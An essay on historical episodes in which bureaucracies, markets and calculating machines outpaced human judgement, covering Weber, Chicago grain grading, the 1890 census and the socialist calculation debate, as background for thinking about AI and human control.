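# Earlier fears that institutions and machines would outpace human judgement, and what they show about AI

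## What does it mean to be outpaced in handling information?

For at least two centuries people have built systems that handle information better, in some respect, than a person can. Government offices kept files on millions of citizens, commodity exchanges combined the trades of thousands of strangers into a single price, and computers took over calculations that had occupied rooms full of clerks. People admired each one when it was new but also feared that decisions would pass from them to something they could not keep up with. Artificial intelligence now raises the same fear, and scholars disagree about how good a guide the earlier episodes are.

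A person, office, market or machine processes information when it takes in data, reduces it to a usable form and produces a decision or signal from it. Danzig (2022) argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that people invented markets, computing machines and bureaucracies (trained officials who follow written rules, keep files and answer to a hierarchy) for the same purpose, to overcome a single mind's limits in handling large amounts of data. He also argues that all three work in a similar way, by reducing the world to a few standard inputs such as a price or a ticked box.

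*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites estimates by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister that the human senses together take in about a billion bits per second, while behaviour expresses only about 10. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains what the lower figure counts. When someone types, hitting a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but hitting the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. Other researchers contest the figure, and even if it is right, it measures how fast people settle on one outcome rather than another, not how well they choose.

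### Four ways to fall behind

A system can handle more information than a person, handle it faster or more precisely, or better coordinate what many people know, but being better in one of these ways doesn't guarantee being better in the others.

A pocket calculator can multiply two six-digit numbers in less time than anyone would take to write them down. But someone has to key in every digit, so in an afternoon it can do only as many calculations as one person can enter.

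A public library exceeds a person in the volume of information it holds, but not in the speed of answering a question. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that a person who reads two books a week for seventy years finishes 7,280, fewer than even an average town library holds. (William Gladstone, the Victorian prime minister, claimed to have read 22,000.) But a friend who knows the subject will answer a question long before someone searching the shelves finds the answer.

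Precision means giving the same answer to the same case every time, whether or not that answer is right. An automated telephone menu sends every caller who presses 2 to the same place. Danzig observes that these menus work well for requests their designers anticipated but leave all other callers indignant. A human operator would be less consistent but much quicker for a caller with an unusual problem.

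Coordination can pool more experience than any one person has. A restaurant's average rating, for example, draws on more dinners than any critic could eat. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a much larger claim for market prices, arguing that they combine knowledge scattered across a whole society. But if the restaurant's cook left on Monday, a neighbour who ate there on Tuesday knows it, while the average rating may take months to change. Anyone who claims that a system has surpassed people therefore needs to say what it does better.

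### Why limited people build large institutions

The standard account of why people need such systems comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who also helped to found AI research. His theory of bounded rationality holds that people have limited attention, knowledge and computing power, and so settle for options that are good enough. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists the conditions for perfect rationality, none of which is met by anyone choosing a job. The chooser would have to know every available option, know or compute the consequences of each, be certain how much those consequences matter now and later, and compare them all on a single scale.

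People can make decisions without all the information that perfect rationality requires, as when they sell a house. A perfectly rational seller would hold out until the expected gain from one more offer had fallen to the cost of waiting for it, which requires a good idea of the offers still to come. Simon described a method that people can actually follow, which he called satisficing. The seller sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it, lowering the price if offers are disappointing and raising it if they are generous.

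People also replace a broad goal with a smaller one whose achievement they can observe, and divide decisions among specialists linked by a chain of command and communication. A city that wants healthy children cannot act on that goal directly, so it has one office vaccinate them and another count the vaccinations. Simon concluded that large organisations are "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute".

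This machinery has to economise on attention. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, quote Simon's 1971 remark that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention". A new office or a new computer therefore eases the load only if it absorbs more information than it puts out, a practical rule that *Information and Attention* takes from the same talk and that many offices fail to meet.

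Dividing attention also has a drawback. Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, looked at how executives read a description of a company in difficulties. The sales and accounting executives found a sales problem, while those from manufacturing found a problem of internal organisation. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) makes a similar criticism of Simon himself, arguing that the man who discovered imperfect rationality in individuals was oddly trusting of organisations. It cites Boeing, Purdue Pharma and the US disaster agency FEMA as counterexamples. The criticism is fair and weakens the idea that institutions reason well, but it doesn't affect the argument that people will build them to handle problems too large for individual minds.

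### Grading grain in Chicago

Institutions rely on summaries, such as prices, census categories and scores, that keep some features of a complex situation and discard the rest. Students of complex systems call such a summary a coarse-graining. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe markets and bureaucracies as producers of coarse-grainings, and count large AI models as one more "social technology" of this sort. They stress that the choice of what to discard favours some people over others. One of their examples is the grading of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago, which Cronon reconstructed in detail in *Nature's Metropolis* (1991).

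Grain used to travel in sacks, and each farmer's wheat stayed separate until a final customer bought it. The steam-powered elevator ended that. It was a tall warehouse where a belt of buckets carried loose grain up to the scales, and chutes then dropped it into bins. Half-empty bins wasted capital, so elevator owners wanted to mix many farmers' crops together, but then no one could tell whose wheat was whose.

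In 1856 the Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, sorted wheat into three categories and set a quality standard for each. A farmer who delivered wheat now got a receipt for an equal quantity of the same category, and could sell the receipt without moving the grain. By 1860 wheat alone had ten grades. A New York dealer could order five thousand bushels of "No. 2 spring" by telegraph without seeing a sample, which mattered because prices crossed the country in minutes while samples took days or weeks. According to Hansen's *Middlemen in the Market for Grain*, middlemen also no longer needed strong personal reputations with their clients and could trade on a larger scale.

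Careful farmers also had reason to want grades. In 1852 four men brought wheat to Chicago. One load had sprouted, one was dirty, one had been deliberately adulterated and one was clean, but all four men received between 47 and 50 cents a bushel.

The grades caused trouble because they left out differences in weight within each grade. Under the rules of 1860, spring wheat above 59 pounds a bushel was No. 1, wheat from 56 to 59 pounds was No. 2, and anything lighter was "Rejected". Wheat varied continuously in weight, but its price moved in jumps. An ounce either side of 56 pounds could change the price of a bushel by ten cents or more. For a family selling 500 bushels at about a dollar each, a ten-cent difference came to $50, a tenth of the year's wheat income.

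Elevator owners could exploit the jumps between grades by mixing grain. Suppose one farmer sold 1,000 bushels of No. 2 at 59 pounds per bushel and another sold 1,000 bushels of Rejected at 55. Mixed together, they made 2,000 bushels averaging 57 pounds, all of it No. 2. If the grades were ten cents per bushel apart, Cronon calculates, the owner gained $100. The owner could have mixed the 1,000 heavy bushels with 3,000 light ones before the average fell to 56 pounds, for a gain of $300.

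Farmers thought this was theft, but it was hard to say what the elevator had stolen. Each man had received the going price for the grade his wheat deserved, and no elevator could operate without mixing grain at least within a grade. There was also plain fraud, with rigged scales and crooked inspectors, which made it even harder to tell cheating from the ordinary working of the system. Farmers couldn't take their business elsewhere, because each elevator had an exclusive contract with a railway and five closely linked partnerships ran all the large ones. When protesting farmers met at Bloomington, Illinois, in 1870, they denounced monopoly and proposed new canals but did not take up the details of grading. Cronon thinks the institutions were too remote and too well hidden for most farmers to see how they worked.

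### Judgement and calculation

The first grain inspectors relied on judgement, meaning a person's decision about a particular case, made by weighing considerations that no fixed rule lists in advance. No. 1 white winter wheat had to be "plump, well cleaned", and two honest inspectors could disagree about whether wheat was plump. Calculation applies a fixed procedure to stated inputs, so anyone who follows it correctly gets the same result. Weighing a bushel to see whether it meets a 56-pound threshold is calculation. Moving from judgement towards calculation made grading more precise, but somebody still had to use judgement to set the threshold at 56 pounds.

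Simon met a purer case in Milwaukee in the mid-1930s. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds jointly, and their heads quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. Simon had learned from his economics books that they should compare what the last dollar achieved in each use and shift funds until the two were equal. But the works department saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation staff saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. Nobody had a measure of what a playground produced, so the heads could not make the comparison, and a faster clerk or fuller accounts would not have ended the quarrel.

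Farrell and Shalizi generalise the point by arguing that optimisation needs a quantity to optimise and provides no objective way to weigh goals that share no common measure, such as the needs of an army and those of civilians in wartime. They are right, but once someone has fixed the weights, calculation can do the rest, often very well, and many disputes turn out to need only better calculation.

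Simon was an enthusiast for calculation and helped to devise a method for planning production in factories with fluctuating orders. The full problem required too much computation, so he and his colleagues assumed that every cost rose with the square of the deviation from some ideal level. Under that assumption, the best production plan follows a simple linear rule, and the planner needs only a forecast of average sales, regardless of how widely sales might vary. The rule is optimal for the simplified factory but at best satisfactory for the real one, and deciding whether it is satisfactory enough again requires judgement.

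### Being outperformed and losing control

Chicago's grain elevators permanently surpassed human labourers in speed and volume. The largest emptied twelve railway cars and loaded two ships at once, at 24,000 bushels an hour. Moving a bushel from rail to ship cost half a cent, less than a tenth of the cost in St. Louis, where men still carried sacks.

They had also lost a good deal of control, but for other reasons: the exclusive railway contracts, the elevator owners' freedom to mix grades, and the owners' private knowledge of how much grain the city held, which let them speculate against everyone else. People had made these arrangements and were able to change them. The first attempt, the Warehouse Act of 1867, failed because elevator owners apparently bribed legislators to weaken it, and because it depended on private lawsuits that no one in the trade dared to bring. The Illinois constitution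 of 1870 then required Chicago's elevators to publish their stocks every week and barred them from mixing grades without permission, and in 1871 the state took over inspection. When the owners refused to comply, the case went to the US Supreme Court, which ruled for the state in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). The elevators ran as fast as before, and the grades themselves changed little.

People can be outperformed without losing control. Danzig describes how organisations train, test and certify junior officials, then keep them under review through probation, audit and promotion or removal. A supervisor can do all this without being better at the junior's job. People can also lose control to something that performs worse than a clerk, as a caller trapped in a telephone menu does. The Chicago case does not show that control always returns. Two decades passed between the first grain grades and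 the Supreme Court's ruling, and the reformers who knew what to ask for were mostly grain traders and newspaper editors, insiders with their own reasons to want the elevators curbed.

How well a system performs and who controls it are separate matters, so every episode of this kind raises four questions that need their own answers. Was the system said to outpace a person's speed, volume or precision, or the ability to pool what many people know? Was that claim true? What did people fear would result? How did they respond, and did it work?

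## Why did bureaucracy seem superior to personal judgement?

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the best-known account of why offices of trained officials displaced older ways of governing. He thought they did the work better. Weber's "Bureaucracy" (1922), a chapter of *Economy and Society*, which his widow published, starts with the features that modern offices share.

In a bureaucracy, written rules set out what each office is responsible for and what it may compel people to do. Higher offices supervise lower ones, so citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to the one above it. Officials train for the work, do it full time and keep files. They apply general rules instead of granting favours case by case. They draw a salary and do not own their posts. People in France and England bought public posts, including army officers' commissions, well into the nineteenth century,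 and could treat them as a source of income. Weber found the same features in large companies, which he considered the strictest bureaucracies.

Weber wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy compares with other organisations as a machine does with production by hand. His list of its advantages begins "Precision, speed, unambiguity, knowledge of the files, continuity" and ends with lower costs. He was comparing it with committees, whose members had to bargain before acting, and with notables, people of local standing who governed unpaid in their spare time. A landowner who sits as a magistrate when his estate leaves him free will answer letters late, and may decide a case differently from the landowner in the next county. Weber thought paid officials were often cheaper even than these volunteers because, although they cost the treasury more, they spared everyone else the losses caused by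 delay and imprecision.

The press and the telegraph spread political and economic facts so quickly that officials came under constant pressure to react sooner, and Weber thought only a strict bureaucracy could keep up. The telegraph also let governments supervise more closely. In Persia, he reported, telegraph officials had orders to tell the Shah about everything that happened in the provinces, bypassing the local authorities.

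Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, warn against reading Weber's model as a description of a real office. The model was an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided picture to compare with real cases, and Weber himself said that nobody would find it in reality. Real offices that lack some of its features therefore don't refute it. But Weber also claimed that bureaucracy spread because it was technically superior, which is a claim about history and could be false. He had some evidence for it, since England, where the notables governed unusually well, was the slowest country to adopt bureaucracy.

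### Making logarithms like pins

Weber's chapter contains no measurements of speed or precision, but some exist from a century earlier for calculation, the most routine kind of office work. When revolutionary France adopted decimal measures, it divided the right angle into a hundred parts instead of ninety, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. Gaspard de Prony, who directed the national land survey, was put in charge of replacing them.

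In an 1824 talk, *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, de Prony recalled that he could not have hoped to live long enough to finish the tables by the usual methods. Then he opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, came across the passage about pin-making, and decided "to manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins". Four or five leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators used the formulas to work out starting numbers, which they wrote on the top line of each sheet. Seventy or eighty others, who needed only to add, subtract and write legibly, filled in the ninety-nine lines below.

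The method is easiest to see with the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The gaps between them are 3, 5, 7 and 9, each 2 larger than the last. Someone who has never heard of a square can therefore continue the table by adding 2 to 9 to get the next gap, 11, and then adding 11 to 25 to get 36. Logarithms are less regular, so de Prony's workers kept several columns of gaps and gaps between gaps, and the skilled calculators gave them new starting numbers at intervals.

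In under two years the three groups produced about 2.3 million numbers, calculating each one twice as a check. About one per cent came from formulas, and the rest from adding and subtracting. De Prony said each worker did 900 to 1,000 sums a day, but at that pace seventy people would have finished both rounds of calculation in about 73 days. Either he seldom had all seventy at work or they seldom reached 900. He also noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers he thought least intelligent. The precision came from how he had arranged the work, and understanding the tables does not seem to have helped.

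Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating engines, concluded that the division of labour works for thinking as well as for making pins. His book *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* has a chapter on the subject, "On the Division of Mental Labour". He argued that an employer who splits a job into steps can buy exactly the skill each step needs, and need not pay a mathematician to do sums.

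A machine could also take over the simplest step. In a letter to the chemist Sir Humphry Davy, Babbage estimated that his engine would cut the number of people needed for tables like de Prony's from 96 to 12. A small working model had already produced 44 digits a minute, a rate he thought few people could sustain for hours, but he never finished a full-size engine. He also worried about errors. A friend had corrected more than five hundred in one set of French astronomical tables, and Babbage pointed out that two people who calculate independently from the same faulty table will get the same wrong answer.

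### The census of 1890

Machines reached government offices in time for the US census of 1890. Clerks had needed almost a decade to process the previous census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *From Tally Marks to Modern Computers* (2012). In 1888 the census office held a contest to find a faster method, using old returns from St. Louis. Herman Hollerith, a former employee, entered a system in which a clerk punched holes in a card to record each person's age, sex and other details, and an electrical tabulator counted the holes.

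The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine* gives the results. Hollerith took 72.5 hours to transfer the data to cards, while his two rivals took 100.5 and 144.5 hours to record it in their own ways. He then prepared the totals in 5.5 hours, while they took 44.5 and 55.5 hours. Hollerith was eight times as fast as his nearest rival when the machine did the counting, but saved just over a quarter of the time when people still had to copy from forms.

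Punching the census cards also took far longer than tabulating them. A clerk punched about 500 cards a day, while an experienced operator could put 80 a minute through the tabulator. The Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census* gives the number of cards as 60 million. At those rates, punching them took about 120,000 working days, and running them through the tabulators once took about 1,600.

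According to The Franklin Institute's *Case Files*, the census office had a population total of 62,622,250 by 12 December 1890, about twenty months sooner than a hand count would have allowed. But the machines could not provide the continuity on Weber's list, because the government still set up a new office for each census and closed it afterwards. In an 1892 report in the U.S. Census Bureau's archive, the head of the office pleaded for a permanent one and warned that the existing system would eventually "break down of its own weight".

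The census also came to depend on its supplier. The government leased the tabulators, and for the 1900 count Hollerith raised the rent to what the U.S. Census Bureau's *Tabulation and Processing* calls an intolerable level. The bureau, by now permanent, cancelled the arrangement. It used equipment designed by Charles Pidgin, one of the men Hollerith had beaten in 1888, while its own staff developed a replacement. The bureau could end its dependence on Hollerith because it accepted slower equipment for a few years and employed people who understood the machines well enough to build one.

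### Rules that become ends

Weber counted speed among bureaucracy's strengths, which would surprise most people who have dealt with a government office. He conceded in a parenthesis that bureaucracy also makes it harder to handle each case according to its own circumstances, but set the point aside as irrelevant to his argument.

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that an office works only if its officials behave reliably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them for it with promotion and a pension. Over time, they come to value the rules for their own sake and lose sight of what the rules were for. The habit that makes them dependable in ordinary cases then makes them unhelpful in cases the rules were not written for.

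One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for US citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials held that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had sailed on an American ship with an American expedition and lived at a base called Little America. They explained that counting the base as American soil would have meant ruling on an international question outside their authority.

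Merton's mechanism is convincing, but he illustrated it with stories and did not measure how often it occurs. Balchen's officials also had a defensible reason not to make an exception for a celebrated pilot. It would have looked like a favour to someone famous, which most people want rules to prevent.

People who complain that bureaucracy is slow partly confuse how many cases an office completes with how long each case takes. A passport office may issue ten thousand passports a week, far more than any committee of notables could manage. But an applicant whose birth certificate has a misspelt name may wait months, because the file has to go up to someone with the authority to decide. An office can complete more cases each week while the unusual ones wait longer than before.

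James Scott, a political scientist, made a deeper criticism in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials act on what their categories record, but these categories, like the Chicago wheat grades, simplify what they describe and can leave out something important. Scott's main example is German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. State foresters wanted a steady income from timber, so they measured forests by the volume of saleable wood. They cleared mixed woodland and planted rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first generation of trees grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up. The second did much worse, with losses of 20 to 30 per cent in some places. The foresters' tables had left out the undergrowth, dead wood, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile, and the damage took about a century to become clear.

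Categories can also change what they measure. French tax collectors once estimated the size of a house by counting its doors and windows, which saved them from going inside. People responded by building houses with fewer of them, and Scott reports that this harmed the health of country people for more than a century. He did not think record-keeping alone produces disasters. In his account, the worst ones also required planners with great confidence in their designs, a state willing to use force and a population too weak to resist.

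Of the four ways in which a system can outpace a person, volume holds up best against these criticisms. Nobody could count 62 million people alone, and neither Merton nor Scott suggests otherwise. A system is still more precise in cases its rules were written for. It is also still faster at large batches of routine work, but often not at unusual cases.

Bureaucracy is weakest at pooling what people know, because its files record only what fits their categories. German villagers who gathered firewood and grazed animals in the old forests knew much that the timber tables left out. Weber himself thought that businesses knew more about their own affairs than any official did. He observed that a business loses money when it miscalculates, while an official loses nothing when official statistics are wrong.

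### Rulers who depend on their officials

Weber feared bureaucracy even when it worked well. In 1909 he spoke in Vienna to the Association for Social Policy, a society of reformers, some of whom wanted the state to take over more of the economy. Weber (1909), in *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"*, accepted that bureaucracy was technically superior and that nobody could stop its advance. But he said rational calculation was turning each worker into "a small cog in this machine", whose only ambition was to become a bigger cog. He asked how to protect at least some of humanity from this "partitioning of the soul".

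In a longer text of the speech, *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, Weber also doubted that Germany's honest and precise officials produced better results. He thought that France, Britain and America, with partly corrupt officials, had done better in foreign affairs. He was judging by national power, a standard that many readers would now reject, but by other standards too, an office can carry out its procedures perfectly and still achieve less than a sloppier one.

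Weber was more ambivalent about excluding feeling. He wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", meaning the more completely officials keep love, hatred and other personal emotions out of their decisions. This appeals to people who might otherwise lose a case because the magistrate dislikes their family. Democratic movements also demanded impersonal rules, because equality before the law does not allow favours. But people who are angry about a particular injustice want a decision that fits the person who suffered it, and Weber thought this demand would inevitably conflict with the rules.

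Max Weber's most useful argument for later cases is that whoever a bureaucracy serves, whether a king, a president, a parliament or the voters, is a "dilettante" facing an expert. Frederick the Great, who ruled Prussia in the eighteenth century, issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Bismarck spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him, and after his resignation was surprised to see them carry on as if nothing had happened.

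This problem of control arises because the master needs information that only the servant holds. Suppose a minister orders a department to halve the time people wait for a pension, and a year later asks whether it has done so. The department's own officials write the report, and they decide which applications count as waiting. If they say that going faster would cause mistakes, the minister can't check that either. The minister can still dismiss people but doesn't know whom to dismiss or when, and a new head of department would rely on the same files. This can happen even when the officials are honest and don't want power. Economists later called it the principal–agent problem.

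Officials make the problem worse by keeping secrets. Weber accepted that diplomats and armies need some secrecy, but he thought officials defended it far beyond those fields and preferred a badly informed parliament.

Weber did not say that officials rule. He pointed out that slave economies could not have run without slaves, so being indispensable does not make a group powerful. He thought that whether officials were gaining power had to be settled country by country. This caution is in tension with his statement, a few lines later, that the power of a fully developed bureaucracy is normally "overtowering".

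### Setting experts against experts

Monarchs had long kept experts in check by making them argue with one another in councils, as Weber described. A king who knew little about taxation could learn a good deal by listening to two officials who disagreed about it. But councils were slow, and they declined as governments came to need quick and unambiguous decisions. Bureaucracy was attractive because it was fast, but as councils declined, rulers lost one of their means of controlling it.

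Weber thought parliaments could obtain some of the knowledge that gave officials their power. In *Max Weber, Parliamentarism and the Rhetorical Culture of Politics*, Palonen (2004) counts him among the few Germans who defended parliamentary government during the First World War. In *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland*, Weber (1918) traced officials' power to their training, which politicians could not match, and their access to the facts of each case. A parliament could obtain those facts for itself by reading files, inspecting on the spot and, if necessary, questioning officials under oath. He wanted a minority of members to be able to start an inquiry, because a majority has reasons to protect its own ministers.

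The Weimar constitution of 1919 adopted the idea and obliged the German parliament to open an inquiry whenever a fifth of its members asked for one. In an early and prominent case that November, a committee investigating Germany's defeat called Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg as a witness. Its right to question him was of little use because he had more public prestige than the committee. He brushed its questions aside and read out a statement claiming that the army had been stabbed in the back.

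### The Administrative Procedure Act

Other countries made officials answerable through law. Sweden gave its citizens a right to see official documents in 1766. In the United States the issue became urgent in the 1930s, when new federal agencies regulated share trading, broadcasting and labour relations. A single agency could write a rule, investigate people for breaking it and judge them. Critics wanted the courts to supervise agencies much more closely, but President Roosevelt vetoed a bill that would have done this in 1940. Congress passed a compromise, the Administrative Procedure Act, in 1946.

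Under the Act, an agency that wants to make a rule must normally publish its proposal, let anyone comment, and state the basis and purpose of the final rule. In formal hearings, staff who investigated or prosecuted a case may not help decide it, and the decision must rest on evidence in the record. People harmed by an agency's action can generally challenge it in court, and judges must set it aside if they find it "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". In 1966 Congress added a general right to request government documents.

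The Act requires the agency to put its facts and reasons in writing, where firms, campaigners and rival experts can challenge them. A judge checks whether the reasons support the decision. Judges are as much amateurs as Weber's king, but they don't need to know more than the agency to do this.

In 1981, for example, the federal road safety agency withdrew a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It argued that the rule might do little good because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) because the agency had given no reason for failing to consider requiring airbags instead. The justices reached this decision without claiming to know how many lives airbags would save.

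These protections slow government down. A major rule can take years, partly because an agency that expects a lawsuit tries to answer every objection in advance. Organised industries also have more time and money to write comments than ordinary citizens do. Most decisions about individuals never reach a formal hearing under the Act. Its rule-making requirements also exempt military and foreign affairs, where Weber thought officials genuinely needed secrecy.

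## Can a market know more than the people in it?

Markets draw on people's knowledge through prices, while officials rely on their files. Prices rise and fall with supply and demand, and people can respond to them without needing to know what caused the change. Whether a government could do the same job without markets became a practical question after the First World War, when socialists ruled Russia and shared power in Germany and Austria. Economists argued about it for decades in the socialist calculation debate, which was largely about who could process the information needed to run an economy.

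### Choosing a railway route

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a government that owned every factory, mine and railway could not tell whether it was using them well. He accepted that it could find out what people wanted. If it handed out coupons for tobacco and smokers swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, it would learn how they valued each. But it would have trouble deciding how to produce things, because nobody would buy or sell its machines, coal and steel, so these would have no prices.

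Mises imagined a planner deciding whether to build a railway. The railway would make some goods cheaper to transport, but building it would use iron, coal, machinery and labour that could go elsewhere. Market prices let the planner add up the costs, weigh them against the savings and compare routes. Tonnes of material and hours of labour cannot be added together without prices, so the state could still order the railway, but only on the basis of vague estimates.

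Some socialists proposed measuring value in hours of labour instead of money. Mises objected with an example of two products. One takes eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, the other takes nine hours and one unit, and each unit takes an hour to obtain. Labour accounting values both at ten hours, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. Labour accounting also needs a rate for converting skilled work into simple work, and Mises thought any rate set without a market would be arbitrary.

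He made an exception for an economy in which nothing changed, since it could keep using the methods it had inherited from the market. But every real economy changes, and he pointed out that socialism itself would change what people bought by making their incomes more equal.

This is a strong argument against planning without prices. Mises also made a claim that was easier to attack, that only private owners could produce real prices. On this view, a state coal company selling to a state iron company could not produce them.

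### A planning board that adjusts prices

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and socialist, accepted that planners needed prices. He suggested that a future planning board should put up a statue of Mises for making socialists face the problem. But he thought the board could find the prices itself. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes the scheme he proposed in 1936 and 1937. The government would own the major industries, and a central board would set their prices, raising a price when there was a shortage and lowering it when there was a surplus. Managers would take the prices as given, use the cheapest method of production, and expand output until the last unit cost as much to make as it sold for.

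Suppose that at a price p, factories want to buy 120 − 2p tonnes of steel tube a week and mills want to make 3p tonnes. The board does not know these formulas. It tries a price of 20 and finds that factories want 80 tonnes while the mills make only 60, so it raises the price. At 22 the shortage falls to 10 tonnes, and at 24 both amounts are 72 tonnes. If the board had started at 30, it would have seen a surplus of 30 tonnes and lowered the price.

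The board only has to notice shortages and surpluses, and the managers keep their knowledge of costs to themselves. This was Lange's answer to Friedrich Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins, who had objected that planners would have to solve thousands of simultaneous equations. His scheme would solve them by trial and error, much as a market does.

Trial and error does not always settle on a price, however. If the board raises the price by 1 for every ten tonnes of shortage, the price goes from 20 to 22, 23 and 23.5, each time halving the distance to 24, where supply equals demand. If the board instead moves the price by 4 for every ten tonnes of shortage or surplus, the price jumps from 20 to 28, where there is a surplus of 20 tonnes, then drops back to 20, and the cycle repeats forever. Lange later acknowledged that he had simply assumed the process would settle.

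### What a tin buyer needs to know

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that economists who started from such equations had skipped the hard part, because nobody ever has all the data they require. He granted that a group of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he had in mind knowledge of particular times and places, such as what a shipper knows about filling half-empty cargo ships, or what anyone knows who has noticed a machine standing idle. Much of this knowledge never enters statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location or quality. People also cannot always put what they know into words, and Hayek observed that they constantly rely on rules and habits they do not understand.

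Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot". But this person cannot see far beyond his own surroundings, and needs some way to fit his plans to everyone else's. Hayek used tin to show how prices help. Somewhere in the world a new use for tin appears, or a source of supply disappears. The price rises, and users economise without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, which become scarcer in turn, so people who have never bought tin adjust as well. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, although perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek compared them to engineers watching the hands of a few dials.

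By this standard, the steel example assumes most of the work is already done. The formula 3p describes what the mills would supply if every manager already knew the cheapest way to make tube and used it. Hayek thought keeping costs down was a constant struggle, and that a poor manager could easily have much higher costs with the same equipment. "Steel tube" is also a category, like the Chicago wheat grades, and a tonne of the wrong diameter in a distant depot doesn't help a factory that runs short today. The formulas also stay fixed while the board looks for the right price. In practice, a furnace may break down or a customer may cancel an order, and by the time the board reaches 24 the right price may be 26.

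Lange's supporters could reply that capitalist companies also use broad categories and change their list prices only occasionally. His board could also let managers negotiate local discounts. But each such change makes the scheme more like an ordinary market, and doesn't explain why managers would make the effort. In his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Jacek Kochanowicz reports that Hayek also raised this question, and expected the state to need an army of controllers to check managers' calculations. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) goes further, arguing that without private ownership and enterprise people cannot create the necessary information at all. This seems too strong, since salaried managers who own little of their company also find cheaper ways to produce. They do, however, usually have competitors to push them and market prices to guide them.

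In the tin example, a canner deciding how much tin to use this week can ignore the cause of the shortage, but one deciding whether to buy machinery for aluminium cans needs to know how long the shortage will last. A strike may end in a month, while an exhausted mine will never reopen, and today's price could be the same in both cases. Contracts for later delivery can help, but only if some of the people trading them know the cause.

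### The market as an old computer

Lange returned to the subject in "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967, two years after his death. He wrote that he would now answer Hayek and Robbins by putting the equations on a computer and solving them in less than a second. He suggested that the market was "a computing device of the preelectronic age". Lange had long thought the underlying problem was the same under any system. Kowalik (2018) reports that when he outlined a textbook in early 1945, Lange gave socialism no chapter of its own and instead included one on the ideal allocation of resources.

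Lange was right that markets can be slow and unstable. One of his examples was the cobweb cycle, which occurs when producers respond to prices only after a delay. Suppose the formulas for steel tube describe pigs instead, and farmers decide how many to raise based on last year's price. After a price of 20, they bring 60 pigs to market, and buyers bid the price up to 30. The next year they bring 90, and the price falls to 15. Then they bring 45, and it rises to 37.5. Supply would still equal demand at a price of 24, but the market moves further from that price every year. Real farmers may learn to expect the swings, which dampens them. A computer can test thousands of prices before farmers decide how many pigs to raise.

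He did not want to abolish markets, because some problems were too large for any computer and socialist countries already sold consumer goods through shops. But he thought current prices were a poor guide to long-term investment, because investment changes the conditions those prices reflect. For example, people wanted television sets only after an industry existed to make them. For investment, he thought planners should choose an aim, such as the fastest growth of national income, and have a computer work out the prices that fit it.

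Lange's computer does not answer Hayek's 1945 essay. A computer can solve 120 − 2p = 3p in an instant, but somebody has to supply the 120, the 2 and the 3. In this respect it is a step back from the procedure it was meant to replace, in which the planning board did not need those numbers because it could watch for shortages.

### Twelve million products

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, supposed that planners somehow had all the data and asked how long the calculation would take. He considered linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for industrial planning. The planner gives each product a weight, and the method finds the combination of outputs with the highest total value that the available materials, machines and labour allow. With n quantities to choose and m limits, the number of steps grows in proportion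 to (m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε), where ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows in step with n, the number of steps grows as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times as large takes about 30 billion times as long.

According to the economist Alec Nove, the Soviet Union of 1983 made about 12 million distinct products. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan for that many in one second. But a coat in Smolensk does not keep anyone warm in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two goods. With a thousand locations, a single plan would take about a thousand years. (Soviet economists had their own version. The foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay recalls Nikolai Fedorenko's quip that next year's plan would be ready, with the help of computers, in 30,000 years.)

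Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps. Computing time grows with the logarithm of the precision, so allowing errors of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves it. Calculating only the prices and leaving firms to do the rest doesn't help either, since no known method makes that easier than calculating the whole plan. Planners could split the economy into pieces and plan each one separately on its own computer, but each piece would then look much like a firm, and the pieces would need something like a market to coordinate them.

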